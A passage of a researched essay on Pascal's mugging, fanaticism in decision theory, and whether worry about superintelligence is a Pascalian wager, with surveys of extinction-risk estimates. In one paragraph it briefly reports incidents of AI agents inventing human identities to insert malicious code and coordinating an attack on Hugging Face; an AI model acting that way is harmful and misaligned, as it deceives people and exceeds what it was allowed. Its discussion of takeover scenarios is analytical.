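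It is hard to say which trade a person should refuse. Someone who stops after 400 trades has a 67.02% chance of 10⁴⁰⁰ years, and must hold that no longer life could make up for a drop to 66.95%. This may be tolerable when the prize is extra years of one's own life, since 10⁴⁰⁰ years is already more than anyone can imagine wanting, but it is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and would then save 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that, if switched on, it will save 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the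 original 10% chance of saving 1,000, although each modification seemed to offer a large gain in exchange for saving one fewer person in an unlikely case.

Fanaticism has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any fanatical theory either ranks some gamble, like the St Petersburg game, above every one of its possible results, or violates an even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A fanatic also prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite prize to any sure thing, and so must prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize. The main reason not to smoke might then be that a non-smoker is more likely to live until someone discovers how to provide infinite happiness, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

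### A defence of fanaticism

Philosophers who accept fanatical conclusions have mostly done so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for these conclusions from weaker assumptions. It opens with a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One is to buy bednets, which would certainly save one person from malaria. The other is to fund research that would almost certainly achieve nothing, on running blissful minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future.

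Most people choose the bednets. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust snap judgements, but a weaker reason to distrust a judgement that people still hold after someone explains the numbers, as many do about the mugger.

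Wilkinson ranks the "Indology Objection" as his strongest argument. It relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if, for every level of total value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. This principle is hard to deny, and people can accept it whether they avoid risk or seek it.

The safe option adds 1 unit of value for certain, and the risky option has a 1 in 100 chance of adding a vast amount, though the argument also works for much smaller chances. Someone who rejects fanaticism holds that, at some probability, the risky option is no better than the safe one, however vast the prize. Now suppose this person cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Their uncertainty about this follows a Cauchy distribution,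 a bell-shaped curve with unusually thick tails, with half the probability within 100 units of the midpoint.

Without either option, the total has a 50% chance of reaching the midpoint. The safe option helps only if the total would otherwise fall short by less than 1 unit, which raises the chance to about 50.3%. The risky option helps if the total would otherwise fall short by any amount and the gamble succeeds, which raises the chance to about 50.5%. With a large enough prize, the risky option also gives at least as high a chance of reaching every other level, so it is better by stochastic dominance.

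But if the person studied the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value it contained, the uncertainty would disappear, and they would again judge the risky option no better than the safe one. They know this would happen whatever they learned, yet they must still prefer the risky option today. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational. They could avoid it by letting the actual value in the Indus Valley affect the ranking, but then the choice between two charities today would depend on Bronze Age history.

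The Indology Objection is ingenious, but fanatics have the same difficulty. A fanatic about to learn what St Petersburg game B paid knows that, whatever the answer, a turn at game A will then look better, yet can't rank A above B now. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies to the recent defences of fanaticism along these general lines. He argues that some of their arguments count only against the less plausible alternatives to fanaticism, and that the rest raise problems that fanatics face in nearly identical form. If so, the Indology Objection gives little reason to prefer fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, takes a middle position, arguing that anti-fanatical intuitions can't all be satisfied but that a person may decline to rank some of the options.

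### Limiting utility

Economists usually avoid fanaticism by supposing that utility has an upper limit. Bostrom's mugging works only on someone who values happy days without limit. If no amount of happiness could be worth more to Pascal than a million ordinary happy days, then at odds of one in 10 quadrillion the best possible promise has an expected value of one ten-billionth of a day, and he keeps his wallet. In the devil's game, the extra years eventually add too little utility to justify even a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them, and the player should refuse the trade at that point.

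A limit on value is believable for one person's own good. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably tedious. A limit is much less believable for the good of others, because the ten-billionth person to suffer suffers as much as the first. A defender can reply that the limit applies to the weight a decision-maker gives to value, not to value itself, and so expresses caution about risk. But Barrett gives an example that counts against both versions.

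Suppose the world almost certainly contains 10¹⁰ happy people, but there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that it contains only one. One option creates 10⁶⁰ more happy people if the world is big and does nothing if it is small. The other creates one extra person if the world is small and does nothing if it is big. If 10¹⁰ people already bring utility close enough to its limit, 10⁶⁰ more add almost nothing, so a theory that bounds utility favours the second option. Barrett considers this preference for a tiny chance of a tiny benefit over the near-certainty of an enormous one "worse than fanatical". Raising the limit would fix this case, but the problem would return in a more populous world, and a higher limit also makes it easier for a mugger to promise a large enough reward.

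Even someone convinced that utility is limited may not be safe. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is true and combines the theories by expected utility. Under plausible assumptions, the person's overall utility is a weighted sum:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Each uᵢ here is the utility according to one theory, and each weight αᵢ is above zero. If u₁ has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small α₁ is, so a person who gives even a little weight to a fanatical theory becomes fanatical overall. Pascal's critics face a very similar problem when they give his set-up some small chance of being right. One can avoid it by acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be true, but that means ignoring the others even when they are nearly as likely.

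### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the simpler approach of treating very small probabilities as zero. The modern champion of this view is Bradley Monton, who defended Pascal against the coin-toss objection in 2011. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who follow expected utility in the St Petersburg game or against Pascal's mugger will very probably end up poor and near death, with no benefit in return.

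Monton adds that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to average out. Someone would have to hand over about 7 quadrillion wallets to have an even chance of a single payout from Bostrom's mugger. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has force for a person's own welfare, but points out that the good of the world depends on the choices of very many people, some of whose long shots might pay off. That helps only if there are enough independent long shots for some to succeed, and at odds like the mugger's there may never be enough people.

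The harder question is which probabilities to ignore. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000 and someone draws one ball from a million numbered balls. Every possible draw has a probability below the threshold, so ignoring them all leaves no outcomes on which to base a decision. The usual fix, tail discounting, ignores only the extremes. It ignores a prize if the chance of winning at least that much is below the threshold, and it treats very bad results the same way. Ignored outcomes can still break ties. With this threshold, only the first 17 prizes in the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth about £17, which is close to what a sensible person might pay.

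Tail discounting gives odd results near the threshold. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating one good life that is just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. And under a theory that ignores a probability of 0.00001, it can still be right to give up any sure good for a large enough prize at 0.000011. A vague threshold might soften this, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. But vagueness can't be the whole justification. Wilkinson argues that if people may ignore a probability because nobody can be perfectly precise, the same leniency lets them ignore one twice as large, then three times as large, and so on up to certainty.

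Barrett raises a different problem. A donor can either give to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 people or fund research with a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But the result changes if there is also a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will come about whatever the donor does. The chance of such a good future is then no longer tiny, so tail discounting no longer excludes it, and the research comes out ahead because it raises that chance by one part in 10¹⁸. Yet the donation is as likely to be wasted as before. Barrett is therefore most attracted to a rule of ignoring tiny chances that one's own choice will make an enormous difference. This rule favours the charity in both cases.

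Any precise threshold may still have one of the problems that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Cibinel (2023) argues that procedures such as tail discounting lead either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. So a threshold is better as a rule of thumb than as a complete theory. Someone can reasonably refuse the mugger without being able to name the exact probability at which they would start to listen.

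### Adjusting for weak evidence

All these proposals take the probabilities as given. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the estimates themselves in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He gives the example of a website that ranks beers by treating each one as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review therefore gets about 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews gets about 4.88. A single review is weak evidence, so it moves the score only slightly from the average.

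Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to estimates of how much good an action would do. Before looking at any estimate, a person has a prior, a view based on experience of how much good actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then produces an estimate X with a standard error of s, which measures how far off it is likely to be. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives an adjusted value of

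X ÷ (1 + s²).

A mugger's claim is so poorly supported that its true value could easily be 0 or twice what he says. Karnofsky represents this by setting s equal to X, so the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). An estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.4, and an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. The table compares this with a cruder adjustment, in which the estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and is otherwise taken at face value.

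| Estimate (X) | Karnofsky's adjustment | 99.99% chance of being worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The cruder method looks far more severe at first, but a mugger can defeat it by adding zeros to the promised payoff. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, adding zeros makes the offer worse. The formula penalizes large claims made without evidence, which is much of what people find objectionable about the mugger. A large estimate keeps most of its value if it is precise, so an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 is reduced only to 8.

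The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under the post, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but held that a normal or log-normal distribution is wrong for cases like the mugger's. Under a standard normal prior, the probability that an action is worth more than 10 is less than one in 10²³, so the prior nearly rules out enormous effects before anyone has offered evidence. Yet some actions, such as developing the smallpox vaccine, do matter vastly more than most. A prior with thicker tails would give such cases a higher probability and would not always shrink extravagant claims towards zero.

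Ord also observed that Karnofsky objects to badly calculated expected values, and that maximizing well-calculated ones is a separate matter. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), which continues Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. This protects him against some muggings but not all. Such an adjustment does not help with the devil's tickets, because their odds are exact and there is no error to correct. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism still has to refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity.

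## The claim that fear of superintelligence is a Pascalian wager

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists at Google in California. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarizes the column Matthews then wrote for Vox, in which he complained that the movement's focus was drifting from global poverty towards an AI apocalypse. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, reprints the reply Matthews kept hearing at the conference. People told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI beat fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future.

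Matthews answered by imagining a wizard who says humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. Anyone who accepts the reply about 10⁵² people should give him the money, however unlikely it is that he can do magic. Matthews recognized this as Pascal's mugging.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

The 10⁵² came from Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains the passage that critics most often have in mind. Bostrom begins with a cautious estimate. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

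10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives.

The larger estimate supposes that people spread to other stars and learn to run human minds on computers. That gives 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each. Bostrom allows the estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and cuts the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

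Bostrom's own figure is a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. On a forum for effective altruists, the post *Help me understand this expected value calculation* asked how he got this figure, which the poster could not reproduce. It seems to be too small by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it does not change his conclusion. An argument whose conclusion stays the same despite an error that large is at least close to Pascal's indifference to probability.

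In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) makes a much more modest calculation. He counts only people alive today, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves a little over eight million expected lives. The table shows how the result of each calculation changes as the cut in risk gets smaller.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people now alive | Expected lives saved, using Bostrom's larger estimate |
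|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (0.1 percentage points) | 8 million | 10⁴⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.008 | 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | less than a billionth | 10³⁰ |

If only people alive today count, a small enough reduction in risk is not worth the effort, but if Bostrom's count of future lives is included, no reduction that anyone could hope to estimate is too small. The probabilities in the table are changes in the probability of disaster, not the total probability. A person could think human extinction has a 50% chance of happening and still believe that their own donation changes that probability by only 10⁻²⁰.

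### Counting zeros

Matthews also complained that these probabilities are "literally just made up". A gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶. In the first case it saves 10³⁵ expected lives, and in the second less than a trillionth of one. Matthews did not believe anybody could tell which figure was right.

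The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that nobody should take seriously the figure of 10⁻⁶⁶, which Matthews had offered as a possible effect of a donation. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. Meanwhile, a presidential election ends in a tie and the researcher wins the lottery for the second time running. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure.

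That rules out 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't establish 10⁻¹⁷ or any other figure. It also assumes that the donation helps. Research meant to make AI safe might instead speed up AI development. In that case the expected number of lives saved is negative, and multiplying by 10⁵² makes the loss enormous. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* lists "self-defeating" among Matthews's objections to the work.

Alexander also thought that people worried about AI seldom used the argument from tiny probabilities. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met defended the institute by arguing that "even an infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity, an argument he had rejected in 2012. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a defence of worrying about AI, also concedes that some "very silly people" have reasoned like this about the distant future. So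 Matthews was attacking an argument that some people did make, though not necessarily one that everyone who fears superintelligence makes.

### One name for four charges

Put as an argument, the accusation has three premises:

1. The probability that superintelligence will destroy humanity is tiny, or nobody has any basis for estimating it.
2. The case for acting against the danger therefore rests on the size of the stakes.
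3. A case that rests on the size of the stakes in this way should not move anyone.

If all three are true, the case for acting fails. But critics who mention Pascal rarely defend all three. They make at least four different charges, and each depends on different features of the original Wager.

| Charge | What the critic believes | What it needs from the Wager |
|---|---|---|
| Too improbable | The disaster is very unlikely | Nothing |
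| Unfounded | There is no evidence from which to estimate a probability | Absence of evidence |
| Swamped by stakes | The stakes would settle the matter at any probability | Infinite or practically unlimited stakes, and indifference to probability |
| Religious in form | The belief resembles faith in a god or an apocalypse | At most, a motive for believing in place of evidence |

*How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor's commentary published by CNA in September 2026, argues that the disaster is improbable. Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, which turns the planet into paperclips, would need planning permission for its factories, and campaigners would go to court and lie down in front of the bulldozers. More generally, the professor argues that intelligence is not power and that the world is full of friction. This may or may not be right (a machine that could outwit everyone might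 also find a way around planning rules), but it is unrelated to Pascal, whose Wager is supposed to work at even odds as well as at long ones. The comparison becomes relevant only if someone admits that the disaster is wildly unlikely and then appeals to the stakes. That is not the position of an AI safety researcher like Irving, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

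The charge that the fear is unfounded comes closer to Pascal's Wager, since Pascal granted that reason could not settle whether God exists. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer thinks the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they don't need huge stakes to make up for a small probability. If their evidence is as poor as the reviewer thinks, their mistake is ordinary overconfidence.

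Sometimes the comparison is little more than a label. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, puts a report on recent incidents under the joke heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". In one incident, an agent invented several human identities while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. In another, about 700 agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. People disagree about how much such events reveal about the chance of extinction, but they are observations, and Pascal said he had no observations to offer.

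The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow comes closest to charging that the stakes outweigh everything else. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), he describes sharing a stage in Montreal with Bengio, who insisted several times that the mere possibility of a superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. If "possibility" means any probability above zero, this is Pascal's reasoning. However, Doctorow also describes Bengio as "very certain" that superhuman AI is close, so Bengio doesn't need Pascal's reasoning to argue for precautions.

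Doctorow's own objection is to ask "how do you know when you've lost?" He notes that companies have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a superintelligence, and that they can always say the next few trillion will be enough. That is a fair question for an investor, but it is less clear why Bengio should have to answer it, since he isn't asking anyone to spend that money. Doctorow ends by offering Bengio a "side-bet" in which they would first build open, public technology to reduce the power of corporations that already do harm. If a superintelligence were still a threat after that, Doctorow would help fight it.

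### An infinite loss on both sides

Unlike most people who bring up Pascal in this debate, the philosopher Derek Leben does not mean it as an insult. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (Leben, 2020) starts from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before physicists switched it on in 2008, a German chemist went to court to stop them, fearing that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none would call it impossible. If any chance of an infinite loss were reason enough not to act, they should have left the machine off.

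Leben therefore ignores any risk below a threshold of plausibility. He then argues that a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, and that there is a plausible chance that this will happen. He finds each premise "extremely credible".

Leben's plausibility threshold excludes wizards, but above it his reasoning is fully Pascalian, because a barely plausible risk counts as much as a near-certain one. The infinity is also hard to justify. He says extinction is "perhaps" an infinite loss because it would destroy everything people know and care about, but eight billion lives is a finite number, and so is Bostrom's 10⁵².

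Leben then considers the opposite risk, that humanity might die out because it had no superintelligence to help it survive some other threat. He takes the idea from Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which computers help people spread across the universe, but people still have to find a way to survive its slow death. If this is plausible too, not building AI also risks an infinite loss. Leben holds that the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he concludes that people should build it.

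Expected utility theory does not support that last step. Let a be the probability of extinction if people build a superintelligence and b the probability if they don't. With an infinite loss on each side,

EU(build) = (a × −∞) + finite benefits = −∞

EU(don't build) = (b × −∞) + finite benefits = −∞.

The two options tie, and the end of poverty can't break the tie, but Schlesinger's rule for choosing between gods does. Under that rule, people should choose whichever option makes extinction less likely, so the choice depends on whether a is larger than b.

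Giving up the infinity leads to much the same place. If extinction is a finite loss, L, and building brings benefits worth B, then building is better only if

B > (a − b) × L.

Suppose a is 5% and b is 1% (these numbers are invented). Counting only the eight billion people alive now, building adds 320 million expected deaths, and the benefits would have to outweigh those deaths. Leben gives no reason to think that a and b are equal, or even close.

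He also treats the choice as one between building superintelligence and never building it. His second catastrophe, the running down of the universe, is a reason to build it eventually but gives little reason to hurry. The universe will take so long to run down that a civilization could first spend a century learning to control superintelligence and lose almost none of the protection he has in mind.

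### Do rival wagers cancel the worry?

The many gods objection weakened Pascal's wager because he had no evidence for choosing one god over another. Acting on fear of superintelligence also carries competing risks. Delay could deprive people of cures, a less careful developer could build superintelligence first, and fear could lead to oppressive laws.

Leben's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how such rivals differ from gods. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons have kept the peace between the great powers since 1945, so a world that had refused to build them might have suffered a third world war fought without them. Leben does not defend this very contentious claim, but scholars can debate it using the history of crises and near misses. They have no comparable history of what happens to people who bet on the wrong god.

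People can at least begin to estimate the harm from delaying superintelligence. New Humanist reports Bostrom's current view that superintelligence is "the big unlock", which any really great future must pass through sooner or later, and adds that it is hard to rally people against a machine that might cure a relative's cancer. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million of the people now alive. Even if a superintelligence would prevent all deaths, which is the most generous assumption, that reduction would justify a delay of about 16 months. If it would prevent only one death in ten, the same reduction would justify a delay of more than 13 years.

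Both figures rest on the disputed assumption that delay makes AI safer, and they exclude future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom included those generations and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Cures and extinction therefore don't cancel out, but how they compare depends heavily on whose lives are counted.

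The argument about careless rivals is different, because someone who says "if we don't build it, a worse lab will" already believes that a badly built superintelligence would be a disaster. New Humanist describes an apparent faith among AI leaders that their own superintelligence will save humanity and a rival's will destroy it. Elon Musk, for instance, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and now vouches for his own company. Diderot's remark about the imam applies well here, because every lab can make the same argument about every other lab, and every government about its rivals.

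If nobody can tell which lab is the careful one, the speech is a reason for all the labs to agree on limits, not for any of them to go first. If some labs are more careful, inspectors can look for evidence of it. The journalist Robert Wright, in Sinica Podcast's *But China!*, treats the national version of this argument as the talking point most likely to mislead people. He may be too dismissive, since a government that slowed down alone, with no agreement and no way to check on others, would be taking a real risk.

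Fear of bad laws is also reasonable. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers, and that decisions about superintelligence may be made in private discussions without proper debate. It notes that the investor Peter Thiel, who gave an early warning about overregulation, has money in AI companies. How much a law restricts liberty depends mostly on what is in it. Legislators can debate it in public, keep its scope narrow and give it an expiry date. The magazine points out that the European Union's AI Act has no such date. At the extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to be ready to bomb data centres that defy a ban, even at the risk of nuclear war. Anyone who agrees has to compare that catastrophe with the one they fear from superintelligence, and can't appeal to the size of only one.

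Rival wagers cancel out when the probabilities are small enough. Thing of Things points out that a person who takes seriously a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future must also consider everything else that is about as likely. Going to work might delay a stranger on his way home, change when he and his wife conceive a child, and so produce the wisest person in history. Human extinction might clear the way for a species of blissfully happy crabs. Nobody can say whether such possibilities are more or less likely than the one a donor has in mind. The many gods objection is therefore strong against donating to cut the risk by 10⁻²⁰, but weak against someone who gives reasons for thinking that a treaty would lower the risk from 5% to 4%.

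### The likeness to religion

In August 2026 a New Republic review of Wright's book *The God Test* opened with Diderot's imam, then asked whether AI is a god, a devil, a successor species, an industrial technology or just a clever trick. Wright draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic philosopher and scientist who believed the universe is moving towards a final, unified consciousness, and presents AI as a possible next stage of evolution. The reviewer replies that evolution has no direction, that bacteria and crabs are still doing well, and that Wright's theory is "mostly hokum".

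That is a serious objection to Wright's account of evolution, but his practical worries don't depend on evolution having a direction. In a more sympathetic review, *AI: A God we can’t trust*, Scialabba (2026) calls the book neither alarmist nor boosterish. The review also describes Wright's concern that an AI could design a terrible biological weapon, and his case for regulation and for consultation between companies.

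The New Republic also brings up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong about a future AI that is mostly benevolent but eternally tortures people who failed to help create it. Like Pascal's Wager, it involves a threat of eternal punishment, but this threat is meant to make people build a superintelligence, whereas the argument that critics call a wager is for preventing or controlling one.

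Other critics see religion in people's hopes for AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology repairs a broken world, prolongs the life of an imperfect body and frees the mind from matter. This dream clearly resembles salvation, but the resemblance doesn't show whether any particular claim about AI is true. Many religions also tell of a great flood, and an engineer still has to inspect a dam to find out whether it will hold.

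The resemblance can still matter in a more limited way. If people believe in a coming disaster because the belief gives them a purpose or a circle of friends, then the number of believers is weak evidence that they are right. Thing of Things remarks that a 50% estimate starts to look moderate among people who are 99% sure of extinction. This is a reason to give less weight to what the group believes and more to its arguments. Shariatmadari (2025) observes in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that everyone has an incentive to disbelieve news this bad, so the same suspicion applies to sceptics.

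People who predict doom also have a poor record. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Predictions of human extinction can only have a success rate of zero, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are better evidence, and so are missed deadlines. Shariatmadari mentions Malthus on population, the millennium bug, and Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. The failed nanotechnology prediction is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, though Shariatmadari adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

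The critic Steven Poole made a similar allowance in the Spectator, writing that even if the online community around Yudkowsky is a millenarian movement, its warnings may deserve the attention people give to asteroids, which are unlikely to hit the Earth but could wipe out humanity. This answers the objection that the movement is religious, but invites the objection that it uses enormous stakes to justify concern about an unlikely event. Concern about asteroids avoids the second objection because astronomers can base their estimate of the small probability on crater counts and tracked orbits.

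A more damaging likeness to religion appears when sceptics ask how a superintelligence would kill everyone. They often hear that no human could foresee what such a mind would do, much as a believer might say that God's ways are mysterious. The professor writing for CNA calls this an "annoying catch-22". The answer has some merit, since a beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without predicting a single move. But the beginner's prediction is based on thousands of recorded games, and no such record exists yet for a superintelligence. A forecaster who can't describe how the disaster would happen still needs other evidence that it would.

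## How probable the disaster is thought to be, and how far the estimates can be trusted

No superintelligence has existed yet, so the figures quoted for the chance of disaster are mostly personal expectations. Insiders call such a figure p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The Pascal's Wager objection requires the probability to be tiny or baseless. Most survey respondents do not think it is tiny, but it is much harder to establish that their answers have a sound basis.

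### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The newest expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as a group of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

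| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so a catastrophe could meet this definition without ending humanity. The institute's summary gives no response rate. It also includes forecasts of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) at 70%, and the general public at 35%.

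The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Just under half of them estimated the probability, with no time limit, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

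Critics objected to both the survey's sample and its wording. A commenter on AI Impacts, the project behind it, noted that only 15% of the researchers contacted had replied, and suspected that those who weren't worried hadn't opened the survey. If all the non-respondents had answered zero, the median for the whole group would be zero and the mean about 2.4%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective.

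AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey worded the question in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a fair answer on wording, at least among people willing to answer such questions, but it doesn't account for those who weren't. All four versions also mentioned extinction or something like it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about their fears. They named misinformation, job losses and surveillance, and only 3% raised existential risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still mention something more likely first.

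Estimates depend heavily on who answers, as a survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026 shows. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the 2023 question and put it to 89 people before and after a talk by Soares. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People who attend a talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are hardly typical, and they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

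*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the 2023 question from 241 language models by 33 developers. The models learned from what people have written, including about p(doom), so their answers should not count as 241 further opinions.

### From zero to near certainty

Individual estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and Meta's former chief AI scientist, at below 0.01% and Bengio at 20%. It lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Roman Yampolskiy, also a safety researcher, at 99.9%.

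Several people gave high figures in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from present models low. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three within 10 years, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

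Irving puts the chance at about 50% but says he is not claiming precision. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes him explaining that he settled on a range of 10% to 90% some years ago, couldn't narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle. This is uncomfortably close to how Pascal treated God's existence as a coin toss because reason could not decide. But Irving also believes that the chance will not fall below 10% before the question is settled, and 10% would be alarming enough. His case for a pause depends much more on the bottom of the range than on the midpoint.

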